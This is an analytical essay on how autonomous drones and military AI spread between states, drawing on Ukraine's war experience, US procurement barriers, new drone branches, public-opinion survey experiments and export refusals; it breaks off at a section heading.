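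Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, reported in June that the American company Enabled Intelligence would train AI models for drones on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. Steckler gives the same number of hours for the driving data of Waymo, the robotaxi company, and argues that nothing comparable exists for weapons in unfamiliar places. Waymo records on the roads where its cars will drive, but footage of Ukrainian fields may be much less useful in a desert or at sea. Maven's first models, for example, performed badly in new terrain.

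Like the war data that Fedorov offered to Ukraine's partners, this is more a transfer than emulation. Whoever labels the footage decides what counts as a target or a decoy, and an army that uses a model trained on that footage adopts those judgements. Bode and Huelss would expect norms to spread this way.

Companies also bring home experience from the war. Many early American drones performed badly in Ukraine. Firms belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did better after they developed and tested their drones at the front. Those drones have flown thousands of missions.

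### Why the United States has been slow

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the defence industry, universities and the Ukrainian forces to find out what was delaying autonomous drones in the American military. He identified eight barriers and asked which of them a major war would remove.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Would a major war remove it? |
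|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best detection models that fit on small devices do about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions | Only in part |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although crews had begun leaving the drones at home | Yes, after early resistance |
| Bureaucratic processes | Nobody had sole charge of buying the Switchblade, because one office handled the aircraft and another the munition | Mostly |
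| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Yes, among the first |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said building drones without Chinese parts costs 100 times as much | Not quickly |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy needed six years after the first flight to clear a drone helicopter for operations | In part, though a minimum would remain |
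| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off an AI update because the crew might have to fight with it | Not quickly |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan could wait an hour for permission to fire | Only in a much larger and faster war |

In 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator programme would deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblades at about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed the procedures it had to follow. Replicator had no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' existing contracts, and a committee from the services chose the aircraft.

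Steckler's evidence mostly supports the organisational half of Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, which he cites. The US military rarely lacks money, since Congress gave it about $1 trillion for 2026. At least five of Steckler's eight barriers concern how the military makes decisions, tests equipment and changes its habits.

The study has weaknesses as a test of the theory. It covers one country and relies on people whose work the barriers had hindered, and they may overstate those barriers. Steckler does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, and several overlap. Under the same system, the LUCAS drone went from a contract of only $30 million to combat in under a year, which suggests that a simple design and a determined sponsor can overcome many of the barriers. LUCAS also required little of the units that received it, whereas a drone that chooses its own targets would need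 new rules about who is responsible for its mistakes.

Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before 2022, and now takes as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This is affordable because most drones cost less than $1,000, and Ukrainian factories can use Chinese parts and pay workers about a tenth of American wages. Ukraine has built more than thirty drone training centres. Its soldiers say a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, while the US Army's new attack drone course lasts three weeks.

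Bondar describes another quick route in Russia, where engineers and volunteers design drones in garages and the state pays for mass production once a design works in combat. Private drone schools then train crews and pass their complaints back to the engineers. The Institute for the Study of War warned in 2025 that the Kremlin's growing control over these volunteers could slow innovation. The Molniya supports Bondar's account, since it began as a garage project and was carrying experimental target-selection software a year after that warning.

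Ukraine is an imperfect comparison for the United States because it is fighting for survival, and Steckler himself expects that such a war would remove much of the American delay. Ukraine's faster adoption therefore supports Waltz's emphasis on danger as well as Horowitz's on organisation. A state at peace that had adopted these drones quickly would be a better test of the two explanations.

Ukraine's two-week approvals mostly cover drones that people fly. It has not adopted fully autonomous drones at scale because pilots still outperform them. The Pentagon saw a similar result in the first phase of its Drone Dominance competition, which had more than $1 billion in contracts at stake. The Ukrainian firm SkyFall and its British partner, Skycutter, won with a fibre-optic drone, which a pilot steers through a cable. They scored 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

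## What armies record and reorganise after watching other wars

An army at peace cannot quickly test and discard drones in combat, so it relies on watching other countries' wars. It sends observers, writes lessons reports, revises its doctrine (the official guidance on how to fight) and sometimes creates new units. These records are the closest thing researchers have to the planning papers that would show one army copying another. A new unit is better evidence of copying than a report, because it costs money and takes people from other work.

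### How a foreign war reaches a general staff

Every army can watch publicly available combat video, but it is the easiest source to misread. According to IISS's *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, clips of cheap FPV drones destroying expensive equipment go viral, while drone operators complain of low hit rates, small warheads, bad weather and jamming. Many say accurate artillery fire, when available, would be faster, cheaper and more effective. An army that learned only from video would probably order too many drones and too few shells.

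Captured equipment corrects some of this, as the Shahed wreckage did for American engineers, but it reveals little about how crews plan and fly. An army needs people near the fighting to learn that. In April 2025 Banco, Landay and Martina reported for Reuters, citing a single former Western intelligence official, that Chinese officers had been behind Russian lines, with Beijing's approval, to draw tactical lessons.

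The evidence for training missions is much better. In May 2026 Reuters reported that China had secretly trained about 200 Russian military personnel in late 2025, mostly on drones, and that some had since returned to fight in Ukraine. Its reporters had seen the agreement, which Russian and Chinese officers signed in Beijing on 2 July 2025. According to Euromaidan Press, the agreement also provided for hundreds of Chinese personnel to train in Russia and banned any publicity. Four internal Russian reports written afterwards describe the sessions.

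NATO and Ukraine share lessons more openly. In February 2025 they opened a joint centre for analysis, training and education, JATEC, in the Polish city of Bydgoszcz. According to JATEC's *One Year Later* (2026), the centre's results for 2025 included a NATO exercise in which the Ukrainian navy led the opposing force. The centre also passes technology to Ukraine, including an AI-assisted guidance system that two types of Ukrainian interceptor drone now use. In Ukrinform's *JATEC’s innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones* (2026), its Ukrainian programme director said that NATO and Ukraine still had no system for exchanging classified information, though he expected a pilot by the end of the year. Individual allies may tell Ukraine more, and learn more from it, than JATEC can.

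Military uses of AI also spread through manufacturers, as Palantir's team in Kyiv showed. Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, which began in July 2025, invites foreign firms to try their weapons in combat. Ruzic notes that German contractors send software updates directly to the front, outside their customers' usual procurement.

### What each army took from Ukraine

American leaders mostly took a lesson about speed. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told troops in September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted a system built to adapt. Military Embedded Systems reported that Dan Driscoll, as Army secretary, had similarly aimed to let soldiers modify and relaunch drones at Ukraine's pace. Both were ambitions, and the barriers that Steckler found in the American system mostly remained.

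In Europe, the war persuaded governments that had doubted the value of drones to start paying for them, according to a London School of Economics paper (2026). The Australian Army commissioned a study by Molloy, who interviewed 38 Ukrainians and Australians and added twelve lessons to the twelve in an earlier study. She found that learning between nations was still "largely unstructured and fragmented", and warned that each country would have to adapt the lessons to its own circumstances. Her interviews are a useful primary source, but some of the interviewees make drones and would gain from wider adoption. Her figures also need checking, because she gives the growth in Ukrainian output from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million in 2025 as 900 per cent, when it is 900-fold.

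The lessons China has drawn from the war in Ukraine are the hardest to establish. The newspaper of its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is often too vague to yield explicit lessons, according to NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute. Researchers therefore piece together evidence from military journals, papers by defence engineers and online commentary, which vary widely in authority. *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow*, the Jamestown Foundation's synthesis of four such studies, warns against treating these writings as predictions of what the PLA will do.

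Chinese officers already believed much of what they now present as lessons from the Iran war. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes two PLA writers, Tian and Wang, who stressed how Iran used cheap drones to exhaust costly interceptors. But Chinese researchers had modelled the same problem in 2025, in a study of Israel's Iron Dome under dense rocket fire. Before the war, a PLA university had also described a system that would combine drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images to direct strikes. The war let the PLA see others test these ideas, which may have raised their priority.

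### Separate drone branches

Ukraine became the first state to give drones their own military branch when President Zelensky created the Unmanned Systems Forces by decree on 25 June 2024. CSIS's *Why Ukraine is Establishing Unmanned Forces Across Its Defense Sector* explains that drones and their software were changing within days, and that units needed someone to organise training, staffing and support to keep up.

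| State | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Decree creates the Unmanned Systems Forces | June 2024 |
| United States | House of Representatives votes for an Army Drone Corps, which the final law leaves out | June 2024 |
| Russia | Plan for a drone branch | December 2024 |
| Russia | Headquarters set up | March 2025 |
| Belarus | Drone troops created within the special forces | 2025 |
| Russia | Officials announce that the branch exists | November 2025 |
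| United States | Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | September 2026, to open by October 2027 |

Russia's drone branch looks like a copy of Ukraine's. It mirrors the Ukrainian branch and has the same name, as TWZ's *Russia Creates New Military Branch Dedicated To Drone Warfare* pointed out, and Moscow announced its plan six months after Zelensky's decree. President Putin instead attributed the decision to the "great deal of experience" Russia had gathered itself, according to Kyiv Independent's *Putin announces creation of separate drone branch in Russian military* (2025). Russia did have that experience, but Putin would be unlikely to credit an enemy.

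One primary source, a 2026 article in the Russian journal *Military Thought*, shows Russian officers studying the Ukrainian organisation closely. The article, which Parfonov (2026) draws on in *Russia’s Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow’s Military Modernization*, compares Russian and foreign drone units. It describes how Ukraine splits the work between a General Staff directorate, which handles planning and staffing, and a separate command, which oversees operations and collects lessons. But the article appeared a year after Russia had set up its own headquarters, so it cannot show that the Ukrainian model prompted the decision. Russia also could not have seen much of what Ukraine's branch achieved in its first six months. Russia probably copied the form because its enemy had chosen it, and filled it with units it had already formed during the war.

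Russia plans a separate drone branch of nearly 210,000 people. One stage needs 77.7 billion roubles (about $900 million) that is not in the budget, and Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* links the pace of the plan to the length and outcome of the war. The plan also places 204 drone battalions inside ordinary brigades and regiments by 2028. Ukraine also combines a separate branch with drone units in ordinary formations. Its commander-in-chief said that drones hit more than 105,200 targets in February 2026, and the separate branch accounted for only a quarter of them, so a state that copied only the branch would miss most of the practice.

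Belarus's dependence on Russia may explain its decision to create drone troops at least as well as admiration for Ukraine or Russia does. Belarus was already making drones in the early 2010s, and its new troops have units in artillery and mechanised brigades as well as the special forces. Yet President Lukashenka, unlike Putin, doubts that drones will dominate the battlefield, according to PISM's *Russia and Belarus Creating Drone Corps* (2025). Russia has proposed building a factory in Belarus that would make about 100,000 drones a year.

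The United States was slow to adopt a separate drone organisation. In 2024 the Army's chief of staff, General Randy George, opposed the Drone Corps because he wanted drones inside existing formations, according to War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal. Ukraine's figures for February 2026 somewhat support his argument. The House passed its Drone Corps proposal in the same month as Zelensky's decree, so it can hardly have been a response to seeing the Ukrainian branch at work.

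Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command would cover all the services and have its own purchasing and new career specialities, but it needs legislation from Congress. A day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to create a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. If both plans go through, the United States will have at least two new drone organisations, but so far it has only announcements and a memo.

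### What China, Russia, Iran and North Korea learn from one another

According to the US Army's *Russia Benefitting in Ukraine War From AI Collaboration With U.S. Adversaries* (December 2025), China, Iran and North Korea are closely watching how Russia and Ukraine use AI-enabled weapons and incorporating the lessons, especially about drone swarms and intelligence gathering.

The analysts worked from open sources. Their 25 notes mostly cite news reports and think tanks, with a few official statements such as speeches by Putin and Iran's supreme leader. None cites a Chinese, Iranian or North Korean report on lessons learned. The claims therefore vary a great deal in strength.

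| Claim | What supports it | How far it is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese parts and software help Russia build drones with AI | Trade data, Ukrainian intelligence and the Institute for the Study of War | Little for the parts, more for the software |
| Iran supplied a Shahed with an AI computer | A press report on debris found in Ukraine | Little, but it concerns one type of drone |
| China, Iran and North Korea are absorbing lessons about AI from the war | Notes to articles mainly about Russia's drones, the drone war and Russian propaganda | Almost entirely |
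| North Korea's troops in the war could speed up its own use of AI | The deployment of thousands of soldiers | The deployment is a fact, the effect a guess |
| Chinese manufacturers work with Iranian drone units on AI | A line in the summary, while the main text calls Iran's cooperation with China and Russia largely opaque | Almost entirely |

The analysts judged that Kim Jong Un's announcements of AI weapons were probably mostly propaganda, and found no evidence that he had offered Russia any such weapons. They were less careful with Iran. Their section on it describes what Iran gave Russia and what Iran spends on AI, but includes little about what Iran learned.

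The Reuters documents, made public five months later, are much firmer evidence. They show a written exchange between Russia and China, mostly about drones and ordinary combined-arms fighting (infantry, armour and artillery working together). They do not cover Iran or North Korea, so they confirm only one link in the four-state network that Kempkey and colleagues call operational. Training under an agreement is also closer to transfer by a partner than to emulation.

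### Would another army fight the same war?

Some officers object that Ukraine's war is unusual, and IISS sets out the case in detail. Small drones multiplied only after both sides had fortified the front, so they may have reinforced a stalemate that already existed. Neither side controls the air, so both use drones for strikes that aircraft would otherwise carry out. The public data are partial and selective. Ukraine's surprise advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 also showed that armies could still move despite large numbers of drones, though Ukraine later lost the ground.

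IISS compares two operations from June 2025 that used similar small drones for different purposes. Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian bombers because its own aircraft could not reach them. Israel used drones against Iranian air defences to clear the way for its aircraft. An air force like Israel's that copied Ukraine exactly would be using drones to do what its aircraft could already do.

In *"We Fight Differently" Is Not a Plan*, Andreasen (2026) responds to American officers who put off change by arguing that their forces fight differently. Andreasen, a US official who had lived in Kyiv, helped bring Ukrainian drone teams to Combined Resolve, an exercise in Bavaria in April and May 2026 that involved about 3,500 Americans. The teams joined the force opposing an American armoured brigade, which had its standard jamming and anti-drone equipment. The drones spotted the brigade's vehicles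 within minutes, helped by the dust the vehicles raised, and the Ukrainians wiped out the brigade in simulated strikes. The controllers had to put vehicles back so that the exercise could continue.

Andreasen credits the Ukrainians' methods more than their drones. Specialised crews watched constantly, spoke directly to one another across units and shared Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map. If he is right, an army that bought the same drones without adopting these methods would get only a small part of the benefit.

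Andreasen's opponents expect drones to remain "dangerous but limited" against forces that manoeuvre well, and they blame Russian incompetence for much of what drones have done. Combined Resolve is evidence against that, because a well-trained American brigade tried to manoeuvre and failed. It is weaker evidence against their point about air superiority, because a brigade exercise cannot reproduce weeks of air attack on an enemy's drone factories, depots and command posts before the ground battle begins. Simulated strikes may also hit more often than real ones, as the Ukrainian operators' complaints about FPV drones suggest. The brigade's defeat shows that the US Army has a serious weakness today, which is enough for Andreasen's purpose, but it does not show that an American war would settle into a front like Ukraine's.

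### Ruzic's three models

Ruzic thinks the main obstacle to learning is how armies buy weapons, and he describes three models. Western armies reward compliance, so a weapon must pass legal review, testing and certification, and typically takes five to ten years to reach troops. Russia puts weapons into combat early and fixes the faults that crews report. China, in his account, combines the strengths of both, because the state sets technical standards and steers civilian AI into military use. He treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that works only because the country's survival is at stake. Other armies could still borrow some Ukrainian methods, such as placing engineers with combat units or tying contracts to results in battle.

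He argues more broadly that constraint speeds learning, because shortages forced Russia to choose weapons that were cheap and quick to improve. But North Korea has been under severe sanctions for years, and the US Army describes it as still in its AI infancy. The same analysis attributes Russia's failure to reach its own military AI goals to sanctions, capital flight and the departure of IT workers. IISS adds that Russia's greater wealth let it spend more on experiments, including the fibre-optic drones that Ukraine then had to match.

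Ruzic anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that shortages of technology or talent can hold an army back, and says that only pressure to field weapons quickly and cheaply helps. This distinction is sensible but makes his claim hard to test, because an observer may only be able to tell helpful pressure from harmful shortage by how well the army did. His Chinese case weakens the claim further. If a rich state can adopt the same habits by choice, as he argues, the benefit comes from the habits, and hardship is only one way to acquire them.

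Ruzic concedes that he deduced the Chinese model from outward signs, since China's institutions are opaque. His best primary sources are two essays by Wang Ronghui, published in the PLA's newspaper in 2023 and 2025, on exploiting delays in an opponent's decisions. The essays are evidence that the idea is circulating, but Ruzic goes too far in treating them as doctrine.

Ruzic's most useful proposal is to judge weapons by cost per effect, the money spent for each target destroyed. He compares a $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets, at $300,000 each, with a $30,000 loitering munition that destroys one. The tenfold gap depends on his figure of 100 targets and on every munition hitting. If half the munitions miss, each kill costs $60,000, the same as for a Reaper that lasts long enough to destroy 500 targets, not counting its missiles. An army that learned the metric from Ukraine would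 still need its own estimates of hits and losses.

### Lessons that suit the people who draw them

A lessons report can justify a purchase that its sponsors already wanted. *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, argues that the PLA's years of investment in AI-enabled swarms and large reconnaissance drones are probably skewing the lessons China draws from Ukraine and the Middle East. Officers looking for proof that swarms matter will find some, and may overlook the cheap, piloted drones that do most of the killing.

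American evidence has the same weakness. The Pentagon ordered its drive for "drone dominance" in July 2025, nine months before Combined Resolve. Andreasen writes that he expected the American brigade to lose and hoped its losses would make Army leaders move faster. The exercise was therefore partly meant to persuade, although that does not make the result false. Driscoll told the Army's main trade show that drones would "absolutely dominate" warfare this century, which delighted the firms displaying drones there, according to Responsible Statecraft. In July 2026 the Pentagon put its drone programmes under one manager and cited the millions of drones its adversaries make each year, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The Pentagon could have made that argument even if the drones had performed poorly, because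 it is based on rivals' production.

A lesson is more believable when the army did not want to hear it. Army Recognition's *China Adapts Russia-Ukraine War Lessons to Shape Taiwan Invasion Planning* describes a US government assessment of December 2025, which found that the PLA had stopped expecting a quick invasion of Taiwan and was preparing for a long war, after studying Russia's failures in logistics, joint operations and city fighting. Few planners would welcome that conclusion, though it helps anyone asking for larger stockpiles. However, the public account comes from the PLA's main rival, and the lesson concerns supplies and time more than AI.

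## Survey experiments on how people respond to a rival's weapons

Survey experiments can test how learning about a rival's weapon affects people's views. A researcher randomly splits people into two groups, tells only one group that a rival has a certain weapon, and asks both the same question, such as whether their own country should build the weapon too. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and fear of war, so the information is the most likely cause of any large difference in their answers. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, chance alone will seldom produce a gap of more than about six percentage points. Researchers can't make the same comparison for officers' lessons reports on the war in Ukraine, because nobody can find out what the officers would have written if they had never seen the war.

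Most evidence on copying is weaker because states that are already similar may make similar choices anyway. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads about a rival, so the two groups do not differ systematically beforehand. However, they measure only survey answers, which may be far from what a defence ministry buys.

### Horowitz's 2016 experiment

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without an operator, cite public opinion partly because the Martens Clause, a passage in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55 per cent opposed such weapons. Michael Horowitz suspected that the answer depended on context. In 2016 he published two experiments in Research & Politics in which he asked a version of Carpenter's question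 and added randomly assigned scenarios.

When Horowitz gave respondents no scenario, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure, according to Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016). Support for developing the weapons was significantly higher among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops. Many respondents still opposed the weapons even in scenarios that favoured them, so Horowitz overstated the effect when he said in a lecture that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries already have the technology (quoted in The Colgate Maroon-News, *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*).

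Carpenter objected that the scenarios gave people only reasons to approve. None mentioned a malfunction or dead civilians. She pointed to research on nuclear weapons by Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein, who found that people's willingness to use them depended greatly on how many civilians would die. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he was testing whether context changes opinions, not measuring the public conscience. He had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons, and had left out a scenario in which they were worse because Carpenter's survey had already shown opposition without one.

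Carpenter's legal argument is stronger, because people's objections may still be matters of conscience even if a one-sided prompt weakens them. Horowitz's design is better suited to studying copying, because a government that wants to match a rival will talk about the rival. In a real debate, though, opponents would respond, so an experiment that presents only one argument probably overstates that argument's effect. Horowitz also accepts that most people know little about autonomous weapons and may have no settled opinion of them, in which case a later argument could change their minds back.

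Horowitz surveyed a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. He was reassured that, like Carpenter's respondents, they initially opposed the weapons. But two samples can start with the same opinion and still react differently to news about a rival.

### Later evidence from the United States

In August 2018, the think tank Brookings surveyed 2,000 American internet users and found that support for AI in warfare rose if adversaries were developing it. In that case, 51 per cent of men and 39 per cent of women were in favour.

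Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Gallup's Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39 per cent supported the United States developing autonomous weapons with AI and 48 per cent opposed it. When the question included the premise that other nations had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. The undecided share rose slightly, from 13 to 15 per cent, so it does not account for the net rise in support. The question, as Gallup describes it, concerned other nations in general, not China specifically as the Axios headline suggests.

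The 14-point rise in Gallup's poll can't be treated as an experimental effect, because nothing indicates that Gallup randomly assigned people to the two questions. Someone who opposes a weapon and then hears "but what if other countries had it first?" may guess that the pollster expects a different answer.

In *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), researchers tested the same idea in a randomized experiment on 2,500 Americans. Telling respondents that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for them. This supports Horowitz's finding from nine years earlier, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most people. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override opposition to a taboo weapon.

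Fear easily explains why a rival's weapons would make people want their own, but not why an ally's would. An ally's weapons make a country safer, if anything, and might let it avoid the cost of building its own. People may instead take an ally's programme as a sign that the weapon is respectable, or that a modern army ought to have one, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect. To separate these motives, an experiment would also have to ask people how threatened they felt and how acceptable they thought the weapon was.

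An experiment can also mention a rival without testing the effect of the rival's weapons. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes an experiment in which every respondent read that an AI arms race between the U.S. and China was beginning. Some then read a short news article, one version of which was nationalist. Because the people who read no article had also been told about the race, the differences between groups show which arguments persuade people, but not whether China's weapons do.

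### Senior officers and other publics

Officers might be expected to react to a rival more strongly than ordinary citizens, who do not choose weapons. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) tested this in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train the people from whom the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short descriptions of the US Army using a new AI system in a large war against a peer adversary. Nine features of the system and its use varied at random, including its accuracy, the number of civilians killed, the rules governing it and which other country had adopted it (China, Russia, Turkey, France, Israel or Saudi Arabia). This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate the separate effect of each feature.

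Officers' average trust in the AI was about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 whichever country had adopted it, although Lushenko had expected trust to be highest when an adversary was using it too. Other features mattered far more. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, while international regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with none. A few officers were warier when China had the system, and one gave a sensible reason not to copy a rival, which was that China might also have developed ways to defeat the system.

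This result is weaker evidence against matching than it looks. Every description named another adopter, so no officer judged a system that only the United States had. Lushenko's design can show that officers care little whether the other user is China or France, but not whether they care that anyone else has the system. The scenario already pitted the United States against a peer adversary, so naming Russia as well may have added little. Trust also differs from demand, since an officer can distrust a system and still want to buy it because the enemy has it.

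The publics of other countries have been studied less. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk that an autonomous weapon would strike the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk affected people in all four countries in similar ways, while the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, though some may have been reluctant to criticise a weapon their own army might use.

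The enemy in that experiment was a state or a terrorist group, but the researchers did not vary which weapons it had. Their finding therefore doesn't contradict Horowitz's, but it does suggest that people in very different countries judge these weapons partly by how often they make mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, also found that error rates mattered to the 999 Americans they surveyed, who chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-backed operation against insurgents. Support shifted quickly to the autonomous drone when its risk of misidentifying a target was even slightly lower. Telling people that a military officer would be responsible for mistakes made no detectable difference.

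A foreign war could therefore change public opinion without making anyone afraid of the state that fought it. If combat appeared to show that autonomous drones misidentify fewer targets than pilots, support for them would probably rise in many countries at once. Publicity about civilian deaths like those at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia would probably reduce it. But armies hold most of the data on errors, so the public would be judging by what armies chose to release.

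### A nuclear analogy with members of parliament

A state may give way to a rival's weapon instead of matching it, as an experiment on nuclear weapons illustrates. The experiment is only an analogy for drones and targeting software, whose use threatens far less destruction, but it is valuable because some of the respondents were serving politicians.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that people would control the launch as usual.

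Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the automated threat. MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down over Estonia when the threat was automated, yet on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less certain of their own estimates and wanted to avoid a catastrophe. The nine-point gap could also be due to chance. If about 50 MPs read each version and answered yes or no, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The result for the public is much more reliable because the sample was about ten times as large.

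Neither group was asked whether Britain should automate its own nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz think it should not, and recommend making sure British and allied forces could retaliate after a first strike. Their experiment shows how a rival might benefit from automation, which could tempt other states to copy it, but it does not measure that temptation.

### The missing experiment on restraint

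Whether restraint by one state would slow the others depends on how people respond when a rival holds back. These experiments compared people who read that other states were building an AI weapon with people who read nothing about other states. No respondents read that a rival had decided not to build one.

Participants who read nothing about a rival's weapons are a poor stand-in for people who believe the rival is holding back. In Gallup's survey, 87 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades, so many people in a comparison group probably assume that China or Russia is already building such weapons. If so, the difference in responses between people who believe a rival is building a weapon and people who believe it has renounced one could be larger than any researchers have measured so far.

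A suitable experiment would need at least three groups. One would read that a rival was building the weapon, another that the rival had renounced it, and the third nothing about the rival. If renunciation cut support for building the weapon from 39 to 34 per cent, the experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect the fall reliably. The researchers would also have to ask whether respondents believed the rival, since a promise about software is hard to check. Renunciation might even raise support, if people saw a chance to get ahead.

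The closest existing evidence is about agreed limits. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, information about competition from other countries raised support for the weapons but did not change support for global cooperation to limit them. In a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 Americans in the summer of 2025, 74 per cent, down from 81 per cent in 2024, wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents read arguments for and against the proposal, which answers Carpenter's objection to one-sided prompts, but the survey did not test whether a rival's actions would change their answers.

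If the Maryland and Gallup samples reflect the same public, at least 27 per cent of Americans both favour a ban and would build the weapons if others did so first. The figure is rough because the two surveys used different wording. The two views are compatible, since someone can prefer a world without the weapons and still not want their country to be the only one without them. Such people would probably support restraint only as long as rivals also held back.

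### How little of this reaches a procurement office

These experiments measure whether people would be willing to match a rival's weapons, which matters most where a government needs public consent. A minister who wants an autonomous weapon will win that consent more easily if voters become more supportive on hearing that a rival has one. But a survey of voters cannot show why the minister wanted the weapon in the first place.

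Horowitz's office got the LUCAS drone funded by winning over one deputy secretary, which shows how few people may be involved in such decisions. A poll of the American public would not have predicted that decision. Protests did not stop Poland's contract with Palantir, though public opposition may have more influence where a parliament takes it up, as the Dutch parliament did.

Respondents are also told as fact that a rival has the weapon, and they are free to assume that it works. Officials rarely have such certainty and must rely on intelligence that may be wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state could bluff about having automated its nuclear forces, and that its enemies would find the claim extremely hard to verify. A state can also hide a capability it does have. Neither voters nor most foreign officers could respond to Maven's part in the al-Baghdadi raid while it was secret.

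A survey also collects individual answers, while ministries decide in groups, after argument and within a budget. Wargames, in which teams of officers and officials play out a crisis, come closer to how ministries decide. A researcher could give every team the same budget, tell half of them that a rival had adopted target-recommendation software, and compare what the teams bought. If teams had to give up other weapons to buy such software, the game would test their willingness to match a rival much more rigorously than a survey question does.

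## When a supplier refuses: export limits and company withdrawals

Sellers sometimes refuse to supply a government that wants to match a rival's weapon. A refusal works as a natural experiment because it changes what the government can buy without changing what it wants. If the government gives up or falls years behind, restraint by suppliers can slow the spread of a practice. If it turns to substitution, by finding another seller or building its own version, the refusal has mainly changed whose product spreads.

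Past refusals are a flawed test of whether a refused state will find another supplier. Sellers tend to refuse governments that are at war or that they distrust, and such governments have unusually strong reasons to look elsewhere. Public records also overrepresent states that found another supplier, because a state that asked quietly, was refused and gave up leaves hardly any trace.

### Armed drones under the missile regime

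The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has tried since 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and of drones that could be used in their place. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* describes it as an informal understanding among 35 mostly Western states. According to Drone Wars UK, its members accept a "strong presumption of denial" for exports of any system that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km.

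The United States was stricter with armed drones than with many other weapons. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) notes that close partners who could buy American fighter jets still had great difficulty buying armed drones. From February 2015, buyers of American military drones also had to accept principles of proper use, such as obeying international law. The US government wanted to slow the spread of harmful technology and influence how other states used it.

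American drones began striking targets in November 2001, and nine years later only the United Kingdom and Israel also had armed drones. According to a count reprinted by Majalla, another 18 states had them by 2019. Of these, 11 bought from China, only France bought from the United States, and the other six made their own or bought elsewhere. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* instead lists Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom as having armed American drones. The lists probably differ because some buyers with permission to arm their drones had not fitted the missiles.

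The Center for Public Integrity reports that China stepped in to supply armed drones when the United States and Israel blocked sales to Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In these three cases, China replaced suppliers that had refused. Myanmar and Turkmenistan also bought armed drones from China, but without evidence that they had first asked Washington, their purchases show only that China was willing to sell. Horowitz and colleagues also linked China's entry into the market to non-democracies' growing interest in armed drones.

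### Who sells drones

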